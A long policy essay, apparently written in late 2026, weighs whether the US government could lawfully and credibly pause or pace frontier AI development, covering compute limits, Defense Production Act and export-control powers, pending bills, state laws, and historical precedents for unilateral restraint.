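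Some details of Amodei's plan count against the charge. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small startups. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would be more likely to ask for federal rules that override state laws and shield it from liability.

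The risk of capture also depends on the type of rule. A requirement to use 70% of compute to serve customers is easy for OpenAI to meet but could be impossible for a new competitor that has no customers yet. A halt would leave the current leaders with the best models on the market. An age rule, by contrast, would restrict the leader most, because it has the strongest model to give up. Exempting newcomers would make compute limits fairer, but large companies could then try to avoid the limits by moving their research into exempt firms.

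### What happens to the spare compute

Companies would probably keep buying chips during a slowdown, and could use them all for research when it ended. Suppose a company normally uses half its compute for research and the rules cut this to 5%. If it doubles its chips during the slowdown and then goes back to using half for research, its research compute will jump tenfold, to twice what it was before the slowdown. Progress could then be faster than if the government had never intervened.

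The AI Futures Project recognises this danger but thinks it is much greater under an international agreement, which could last for decades and allow a huge stock of chips to build up. An American slowdown might last a year. IFP would have companies use the spare compute for other useful work during the slowdown, such as serving more customers, though the companies could quickly switch those chips back to training.

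A short slowdown could still end badly. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if China comes close to overtaking it, which is when the government would have the least patience for safety checks. The government could lift the limits on compute gradually or keep the age rule in force for longer. Either step would make the acceleration less dangerous, but also less likely to keep the United States ahead.

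## What the US government has the legal power to do

Compute limits, waiting periods and embedded evaluators all need a legal basis that would survive a challenge from some of the world's richest companies. Congress could provide one, since the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce. A president acting alone has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) surveyed those statutes and concluded that a president could not use them to build a full licensing system for frontier AI. A temporary pause requires much less legal authority than a licensing system.

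### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies and inspect their premises. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. Critics objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues find this unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making any complex product. Trump has since rescinded Biden's order. A new one could support much of what evaluators would do, but it could not stop a training run.

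Title I of the act lets the president compel companies to put government orders first, a power the government uses routinely. The government can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use these powers to limit AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work first. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause, an order to reserve all data-centre capacity for outside customers, would fit the same language. No other existing statute comes as close to covering training and internal use.

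But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and they use the act as a whole to get more of something. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used it to get more masks and ventilators. In 2026, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries and storage (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*). Even Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), which calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention, mainly criticises subsidies to favoured industries.

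According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips are scarce, but in a pause the government would not need them for anything, so its lawyers would have to stretch a rule about shortages to cover a danger. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would also require a declared emergency or disaster, but that would not be much of an obstacle, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

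Section 708 is less dramatic but probably more useful. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues mention agreements to pause, or to set a pace for larger training runs. Section 708 could remove much of the legal difficulty Amodei sees in coordination between companies, but any company could refuse to take part.

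Most of the act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the text of the stopgap spending law that set this date, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law in early September. Section 708 is one of the few parts with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If the rest lapsed, a president could still broker a pause but could no longer use the act to order one.

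### Export controls and emergency powers

The chip rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also covers software. The Act's main advantage is speed, because the Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. Congress also exempted these controls from most of the procedural law that companies use to challenge regulations, so companies are left mainly with constitutional claims.

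The act regulates exports and not training, but showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If the government put an unreleased model on the control list, its developer would have to get licences for many of its foreign researchers or deny them access, though permanent residents are exempt. That would slow research at companies with many foreign staff, but the restriction would depend on nationality rather than risk, and American employees could continue the same work. The rules generally stop applying once a company has published a model's weights.

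Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares an emergency can block transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must originate largely abroad. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could use IEEPA to make American companies pass safety evaluations before they sell AI services overseas. But a company that trains a model in Texas for its own use may have no foreign transaction to block. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.

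The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president shut down or seize electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including servers. Bullock and colleagues think a president is unlikely to use it for this. A Lawfare article on whether a president could require the vetting of AI models shortlists the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, but quickly dismisses the last two.

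The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is weaker still. It lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret when disclosure would harm national security. AI companies can avoid it by keeping their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. A secrecy order also would not stop a company from using its own method to build a stronger model, because the order restricts disclosure. At best, the act could keep a few inventions from reaching competitors.

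### What the courts would have to decide

The US government has already threatened to use Title I to loosen limits on AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he would invoke it unless the company let the Pentagon use its models without Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the government had a fair argument for demanding the existing model on new terms but a weaker one for demanding a retrained model, because the act does not clearly let a president demand a product that a company doesn't make. A pause avoids that problem because it requires no new product.

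The act carries criminal penalties, so companies would probably comply with such an order under protest while asking a judge to suspend it. Rozenshtein notes that judges can sometimes do this within days. An American pause might last a year at most, so the ruling on that request could matter more than the final judgment.

The companies' best argument would be that Congress never gave the president this power. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. An order under Title I would be easier to defend, since Congress did authorise the president to allocate facilities. But under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they read a statute as giving the executive vast economic power. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against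 the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Halting development across the AI industry would look like a major question to most judges, though they might give the president more latitude after a serious AI incident.

Free speech is a weaker objection to limits on compute than to rules about what models say. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because source code can be protected speech. Bullock and colleagues think the government may have a better case for restricting weights, since people cannot read them and they only tell a computer what to do. An order to retrain a model with different values could amount to forcing the company to express views it rejects, but a cap on compute applies whatever the model's values are. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies must publish their safety research is more vulnerable to a free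 speech challenge, since it would compel them to speak.

The companies could also claim that a pause takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. This would be a serious claim, because chips worth billions of dollars would sit idle. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, even though landowners could build nothing in the meantime. AI companies, by contrast, could still sell access to their existing models during a pause. They would have a better claim if they were forced to publish their research, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. A company that won either claim would normally receive payment, and the pause would stay in force.

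### Whether Washington could start today

The AI Futures Project claims that the government could require pacing now "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", but concedes that some of its proposals and an agency that could compel audits may need action by Congress. The table shows the best existing legal power for each measure.

| Measure | Best existing power | Main weakness |
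|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and internal models | DPA, section 705 | Provides information but stops nothing |
| Pause agreed between companies | DPA, section 708 | Any company can refuse |
| Compulsory pause or compute shares | DPA, Title I | Untested, and open to a major questions challenge |
| Age limit on models used in research | DPA, Title I | Hard to present as allocating a scarce resource |
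| Embedded evaluators | Conditions in federal contracts | Companies can give up the contracts |
| Cap on risk | No good fit | Probably needs a regulator created by Congress |

The claim is right about the practical side of a pause, since idle chips need little supervision. It is too optimistic about the law. A president could order a pause tomorrow, but nobody can be confident that the order would survive a month of legal challenges.

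Legal uncertainty can also help the government, because companies may comply with a threat rather than fight it in court. In 2026 the government got Anthropic to take models offline and OpenAI to delay one. Several frontier companies have also called for pacing their own development. A president who wanted a pause of a few weeks could therefore probably get one. The president would need Congress for a pause of a year, or for any rule that evaluators have to enforce against an unwilling company.

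### The June order and the White House Accord

The federal rules in force in December 2026 do not limit the pace of AI development. Trump's executive order of June 2026 left out mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

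On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

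1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

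The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, treated the problem as solved. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

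The first layer matters most for pacing because it covers models during training. But a company could follow all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The promises might also have some unintended legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A company that advertised these controls without having them would risk such action.

### What the bills would let the government block

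Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One is the FRONTIER Act, which could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo 2026). The bills differ greatly in what they would let the government stop.

A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill under which the Department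 of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is far stricter. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

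| Proposal | What the government could stop | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | Nothing directly | Not applicable |
| Kill-switch bill, July | A model in use | That one of certain emergencies exists |
| Senate draft, September | The release of a model | That the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | A model | An imminent catastrophic risk, proved to a court |
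| Sanders and Casar, September | Superintelligence and its listed precursors | Only that a system has the listed traits |

Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent. That is much harder than showing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", the standard Anthropic had wanted in June for blocking or deterring deployment, and by the time the government has proof, it may be too late. The main danger from automated AI research is that control weakens gradually through steps that each look tolerable, so a single step might never meet the draft's test. Amodei's November principles, which cover training and internal use, are much closer to what pacing requires.

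The Sanders and Casar bill has the opposite problem. Officials could act early because they would not have to prove any danger, but what the bill bans would depend entirely on its list of traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the list covers systems people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address the fear behind the July letter more directly.

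Other Democrats would rely more on the courts. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Liability could make companies more careful, but it would work poorly for an accident so severe that nobody could sue afterward.

None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. The Democrats who take control in January could pass a bill, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

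### State laws and a lawsuit

States can pass AI laws without Trump's signature. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. California's SB 27, which limits research compute and the age of models, shows that a state can try to control the pace of frontier AI development. The companies could argue that one state may not regulate research in another, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that applied to farms in other states.

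President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Baker Botts' *March 2026* explains that the order does not itself invalidate any state law. The order directs federal agencies to prepare lawsuits and attach conditions to federal funding, and the Justice Department has set up a task force for the lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a president generally cannot override state laws by executive order, but Congress can override them through legislation.

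The June House draft therefore threatens states' ability to pace AI development, because it would bar them for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In August the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030, so the ban could be in force when limits matter most. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would partly override them, though the company has promised to rewrite that passage. A federal bill that replaced strict state rules with audits could therefore leave the country with less power to slow AI than it has now.

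On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger.

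Those laws allow judges to order a company to stop an unfair practice. But private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property because of the practice, and most of the feared harm from AI lies in the future. A judge would also have to decide how dangerous frontier AI is, a question on which experts disagree, and then supervise a ban without a staff of evaluators. The suit is unlikely to stop development, but if it reaches discovery, it could force the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

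### Whether frontier development could move abroad

A company could avoid a limit that applied only inside the United States by moving its training runs abroad. This could take only weeks, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon already run data centres around the world. Courts usually assume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so an order under the DPA might not cover those sites. Congress could close this gap with a new law that regulates American companies wherever they operate. American sanctions on Iran already bind the foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

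The government can require a licence to send model weights abroad, because doing so is an export. The Biden administration wrote such a rule in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 show how quickly a government can reintroduce such restrictions. These restrictions are harder to enforce than to write, because a model's weights fit on a few hard drives.

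Researchers are the hardest to keep in the country. Existing rules forbid "US persons", including American citizens and companies, from supporting certain foreign activities without a licence, even when they live abroad. The rules cover missiles, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, some military intelligence work and the production of certain chips in China. A researcher who joins an AI company in London or Dubai to do general AI research would normally break none of them. Former employers could sue over stolen trade secrets, but researchers would still take their knowledge with them. Foreign researchers could leave even more freely, and a pause that left them with little to do would give them a reason to go.

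Whole companies would find it harder to leave. If a foreign buyer tried to acquire one, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the sale and recommend that the president block it, under a part of the DPA that does not expire. A company that set up abroad on its own would still need advanced chips, and the United States can restrict their sale even when TSMC makes them. It would also need electricity and data-centre space on a scale that few countries can offer at short notice.

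Leakage is therefore a modest problem for a pause of less than a year, if the law covers American companies' foreign data centres. During a pause of several years, an ally with enough electricity could attract researchers and investors and build a frontier company. The US government could then withhold chips from that ally or ask it to adopt the same limits.

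## Whether a first step would be believed and matched

Even a lawful American limit on AI would achieve little if everyone expected the US government to drop it within months. Three audiences would have to find the limit credible, and each would look at different evidence.

American AI companies would ask whether the limit would last and whether their competitors had to obey it too. If they expected it to lapse, they would keep their training teams together, stock up on chips and prepare the next run, which would make lifting the limit more tempting. Allies would ask whether their own sacrifices could be wasted. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would have little reason to give up Chinese customers for ASML and TSMC if Washington might trade away the chip controls in its next deal with Beijing. China would have the hardest task, because it would have to judge both whether American companies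 had slowed down and how long they would stay slow. It couldn't confirm a slowdown from public laws and fines alone, because most research inside OpenAI or Anthropic is not public.

### Why governments abandon their own limits

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce now but not the best one to carry out later. A government that vows never to pay ransoms wants kidnappers to believe it, but once they hold a hostage, paying may look like the lesser evil. Limits on AI have the same weakness. If they work, voters see falling share prices and Chinese models at the top of the rankings, but not the catastrophe that the limits prevented. So a president who sincerely announced a one-year pause in January might have good reasons to end it in June.

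The next president may never have wanted the limit. Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI as one of his first acts in office. A pause would cost AI companies far more than that order's reporting rules did, so they would lobby much harder to end it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can tie their hands, by creating a situation in which their own public would punish them for backing down. Or they can sink costs, by paying up front for something, such as mobilising troops, that an insincere leader would not think worth the money. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

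An act of Congress would tie a president's hands more tightly than an executive order, because a successor could not repeal it alone. Leaving data centres idle would sink costs, but the companies would still have chips ready for a quick restart. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by Quek, adds two more kinds of signal: costs that a government pays in instalments, and costs that it pays at the start but can later reduce. Rebuilding data centres so that they could only serve customers would be a reducible cost, because companies would recover some of the expense during a long pause but waste it in a short one. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low, whereas the other signals worked when costs were high.

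To signal good faith, a pause would have to be longer than a government seeking dominance would accept. Suppose a US government secretly sought dominance and valued a Chinese slowdown as much as four extra months of lead. It would accept a one-month pause to get that slowdown, so Beijing could learn nothing about its motives from a pause that short. A five-month pause would be more convincing, since only a government that feared its own models would think the slowdown worth the delay. But the American lead is only about four to eight months, so a pause long enough to prove good faith might use up most of it.

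### The escape clause

The AI Futures Project proposes letting the United States speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The permitted level of risk would also depend on China's conduct, so Washington could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China accelerated.

Congress probably wouldn't pass a pause without such a clause, since few senators would vote to pause while China overtook the United States. To Beijing, however, the clause means that the United States will hold back only while it is ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that matching the pause would keep China in second place, and that the United States would end its own pause as soon as China did well.

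The clause also gives China a reason to hide its progress. If Beijing wanted the pause to continue, Chinese companies could avoid triggering the clause by delaying the release of their strongest models. An American president who wanted to end the pause could probably find a reason to, since published estimates of China's lag vary widely.

Better drafting could help. Congress could allow a restart only if China took a specific step, such as beginning a training run above a stated size, and not merely because it had nearly caught up. Beijing could then keep the pause going by not taking that step. Congress could also make any restart gradual and keep embedded evaluators, incident reports and security rules in force permanently, since these would reduce the US lead only slightly. But critics at home would find such a condition less reassuring, because China might catch up through better algorithms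 without triggering a restart, and any exit easy enough to satisfy them would worry Beijing.

### Why a small first step might draw an answer

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that rivals could escape an arms race without first trusting each other. In 1962 he proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, in which one side begins with a conciliatory step. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes this step as small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and indisputable enough to show a real change. If the other side reciprocates, the first takes a bigger step.

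Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an Oregon magazine, quotes Osgood's rules. The first side should announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other to respond in some form it chooses. The steps should span several fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons. The first side should also keep taking steps for a considerable time, even if the other does not respond immediately.

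In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon agreed on a hotline, and by August they had a treaty against atmospheric tests. According to the Belfer Center, they also made matching cuts to defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear weapons material.

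This is the best-known success of Osgood's approach, but neither side gave up much. Both kept testing underground, and Clinton St. Quarterly argues that the treaty ended up legitimising those tests. By autumn the exchange had stalled, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. It is also unclear how far Kennedy was following a plan. The Belfer Center says he knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser later said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the first.

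Osgood assumed that fear drives the race. Arbel and Tokson describe the US-China competition as a security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's defensive measures for threats and speeds up in response. If they are right, an American slowdown would remove one of China's reasons to hurry. But if China mainly wants the economic and military rewards of leading, a slowdown would give it an opportunity to take the lead.

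### Why a first step might backfire

Economists who study pollution have reached a gloomier conclusion. The standard model comes from Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*. Each country i chooses how much to cut its emissions, qᵢ, so as to maximise

B(Q) − C(qᵢ),

where Q is the total cut by all countries, B is the country's own benefit from it and C is the cost of its own share. The country keeps cutting until one more unit would cost it as much as it gained. Each extra unit brings less benefit than the last and costs more. When one country does more than its self-interest requires, further cuts are therefore worth less to the others, and they do less.

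If other countries cut emissions by one more unit, a country changes its own cut by B″/(C″ − B″), where B″ and C″ measure how fast the benefit and cost of an extra unit change. B″ is negative and C″ is positive, so the result lies between −1 and 0, which means the country offsets part of the others' extra cut but never all of it. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives a version with five countries.

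| | Cut by country 1 | Cut by each of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows self-interest | 30 | 47 | 218 |
| Country 1 does more | 40 | 46 | 224 |
| Best outcome for all five together | 79 | 79 | 397 |

Country 1 does ten extra units, but the total rises by only six because the other four countries each do one unit less. The total is still far below what cooperation could achieve.

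The result can be worse if negotiations follow. A country that has committed to large emissions cuts will keep making them even if the talks fail. The others then have less to lose from failure and can hold out for easier terms. Hoel showed that the eventual agreement may cut total emissions by less than if the first country had waited.

Hoel left out the possibility that one country's example changes how others behave. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students, who played countries in groups of five for ten rounds. In half the groups, one student moved first while the rest watched. Most of these leaders began with cuts close to the best outcome for everyone. Few followers made similar cuts, and most exploited those who did. The conditions were unfavorable to leadership, because the researchers had taught the students the selfish solution beforehand and gave them no way to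 talk to or punish each other, both of which governments can do.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) shows one way a first step can work. Suppose nobody knows how expensive emissions cuts are, the costs are similar everywhere, and one country privately discovers they are low. Announcing this wouldn't convince the others, because the country would want them to believe it even if it were false. But it can cut its own emissions so deeply that the policy would make sense only if cuts were cheap. The others then learn that costs are low and cut more too.

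Brandt also warns of a first mover's "curse". The country most likely to go first is the one that expects the best response from the others, so it has probably overestimated that response. In AI, the United States is the only plausible first mover, so the curse applies to its successive administrations. The one that slows American AI in the hope of a Chinese response will probably be the one most optimistic about how Beijing will respond.

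### Which assumptions hold for AI

The harm from a loss of control would cross borders as pollution does, but restraint by one country would make restraint by the others more worthwhile, whereas in Hoel's model it makes it less so. If American AI carries a 40% risk of a global catastrophe and Chinese AI an independent 20%, the total risk is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. If China then halves its own risk to 10%, the total falls by six percentage points, to 46%. But if the United States has already reduced its risk to 10%, the same Chinese step lowers the total by nine points, from 28% to 19%. China gains more from being careful when America is careful too, because there is a better chance that the world survives to benefit.

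This holds only if Beijing believes in the danger and cares about it more than about getting ahead. Hoel's model also leaves out the strategic advantage of getting ahead. No country gains such an advantage by polluting the most, but China might gain one by developing AI while America paused. An American slowdown would make that advantage easier to gain, which could easily outweigh the three extra points of safety.

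Chinese developers' dependence on American models makes a first step safer than Hoel's model would suggest. When one country burns less coal, others can burn more, but Chinese AI companies might slow down without choosing to if the United States paused. Hoel's warning about bargaining applies better to AI. An unconditional American pause would give Beijing much of the safety it could otherwise have obtained through concessions. The escape clause weakens the signal of restraint but preserves some bargaining power, because the United States can still threaten to resume.

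Brandt's argument applies as well, since American companies have the most capable models and would see signs of danger first. If Washington accepted heavy losses to slow these companies down, Chinese officials might infer that it had found something alarming. The inference would be weak if they thought the problem was specific to American models. Publishing the evidence would help, and sharing safety methods would make it easier for China to follow. *Leadership and Climate Policy*, a 2021 working paper on emissions, suggests that the amount shared matters. It finds that even where followers can learn from a leader's technology, leadership lowers global welfare unless these spillovers are large enough.

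Kennedy could wait for Moscow to respond because the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and a pause in testing did not put them at risk. An American AI pause might last six to 12 months before China caught up. That leaves little time for the series of small steps Osgood advised, especially if Beijing takes months to respond to each. The steps also have to be visible, and Chinese officials cannot see whether a model in an American data centre is helping to train its successor.

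### Four earlier first steps

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The United States then destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but soon afterwards it greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

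The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. Nixon had given up little, because his military considered germ weapons unreliable and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans were only hiding the work better, even though the Americans had destroyed their weapons and dismissed their researchers. A distrustful rival may thus dismiss even a real concession. AI research is similarly hard to check, because the computers that serve customers can also train models.

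In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, hoping that other countries would follow. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can fuel reactors or be used in bombs, as India had shown with its nuclear test in 1974. France and Britain later expanded their reprocessing, and Japan opened its first plant that year. France and West Germany did stop offering such plants for export, but more because of American pressure than because of Carter's example.

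Other countries could verify Carter's ban on commercial reprocessing without spies, because reprocessing plants are large and few. Under the ban, the American industry lost a nearly finished plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, which never opened. But the United States had plenty of uranium, whereas France and Japan had little and saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imports. The American example therefore did not show them what they would lose by giving up reprocessing. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not resume because fresh uranium was cheaper.

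On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and most of its ships, and destroy about 2,000 of them. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps for the much larger Soviet arsenal. Neither side waited for a treaty, and together they took thousands of warheads out of service.

Neither leader offered inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Both sides gave up little, because Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe and many of the weapons had lost their purpose. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both leaders also feared that anyone might get hold of the warheads scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union. This is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because the danger was that governments would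 lose control of their own weapons. But Gorbachev could see that danger in his own country without relying on Bush's word.

The American ban on most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, shows how an example can spread through companies. Regulators ordered the ban in March 1978. According to the Environmental Protection Agency notice *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October and stop filling cans with them in December. A rule in the Federal Register (1993) reports that aerosols had made up over half of American CFC use, and that the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95%.

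In Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982), Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter estimate that the American share of world CFC emissions fell from about 50% to roughly 20%. They warn that the United States had offered everyone else a "free ride" and may have "seriously eroded its bargaining leverage", because most remaining emissions now came from other countries. Hoel later described this outcome in theory.

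Other countries partly followed the American lead on CFC sprays. Sweden also banned them, Canada reduced their use, and West German industry agreed with its government to cut CFCs in aerosols by 30%. The European Community adopted a similar target for the end of 1981. British manufacturers thought the Americans had acted too hastily, but they were preparing new formulas too. They could save on research by buying American cans and analysing the contents, and the replacement gases were cheaper. Compliance was also easy to check by testing a can.

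A treaty took much longer, and by the mid-1980s growth in other uses of CFCs had cancelled out much of the gain. In September 1987, nine years after the American ban, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) summarises it as a commitment to halve certain CFCs by 1998. The loss of bargaining power had not prevented an agreement. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains that the United States stood to gain so much that the required cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. American companies were also leading the search for substitutes.

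In all four cases, the first mover gave up something it could easily spare, which seriously limits what the cases can show about a pause in AI. A pause would idle equipment worth many billions of dollars in an industry that both governments consider vital. The cases also suggest that being able to check compliance mattered less than wanting the same thing. Hardly anyone copied Carter when he stopped reprocessing, even though everyone could see that he had. Bush and Gorbachev both wanted to be rid of the weapons, and their cuts went ahead although nobody could properly check them.

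### How Beijing might answer

China's stated priorities suggest that it might not rush to exploit an American pause. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and government services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description, since it sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, including 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Planned investment is also consistent with this. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

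But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and they could change if either became plentiful or if American companies stopped pulling ahead. Some Chinese companies already aim higher. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. An American pause would let such companies catch up with American models and win customers, and Beijing would have to give up those sales if it matched the pause.

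Chinese leaders take some of the dangers seriously. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. A government-backed safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the risks. Beijing could use this language to justify restraint if it wanted to, but neither text limits how fast Chinese companies may improve their models. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay, but he is an American executive who also supports strict chip controls, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an American law that was already costing American companies money.

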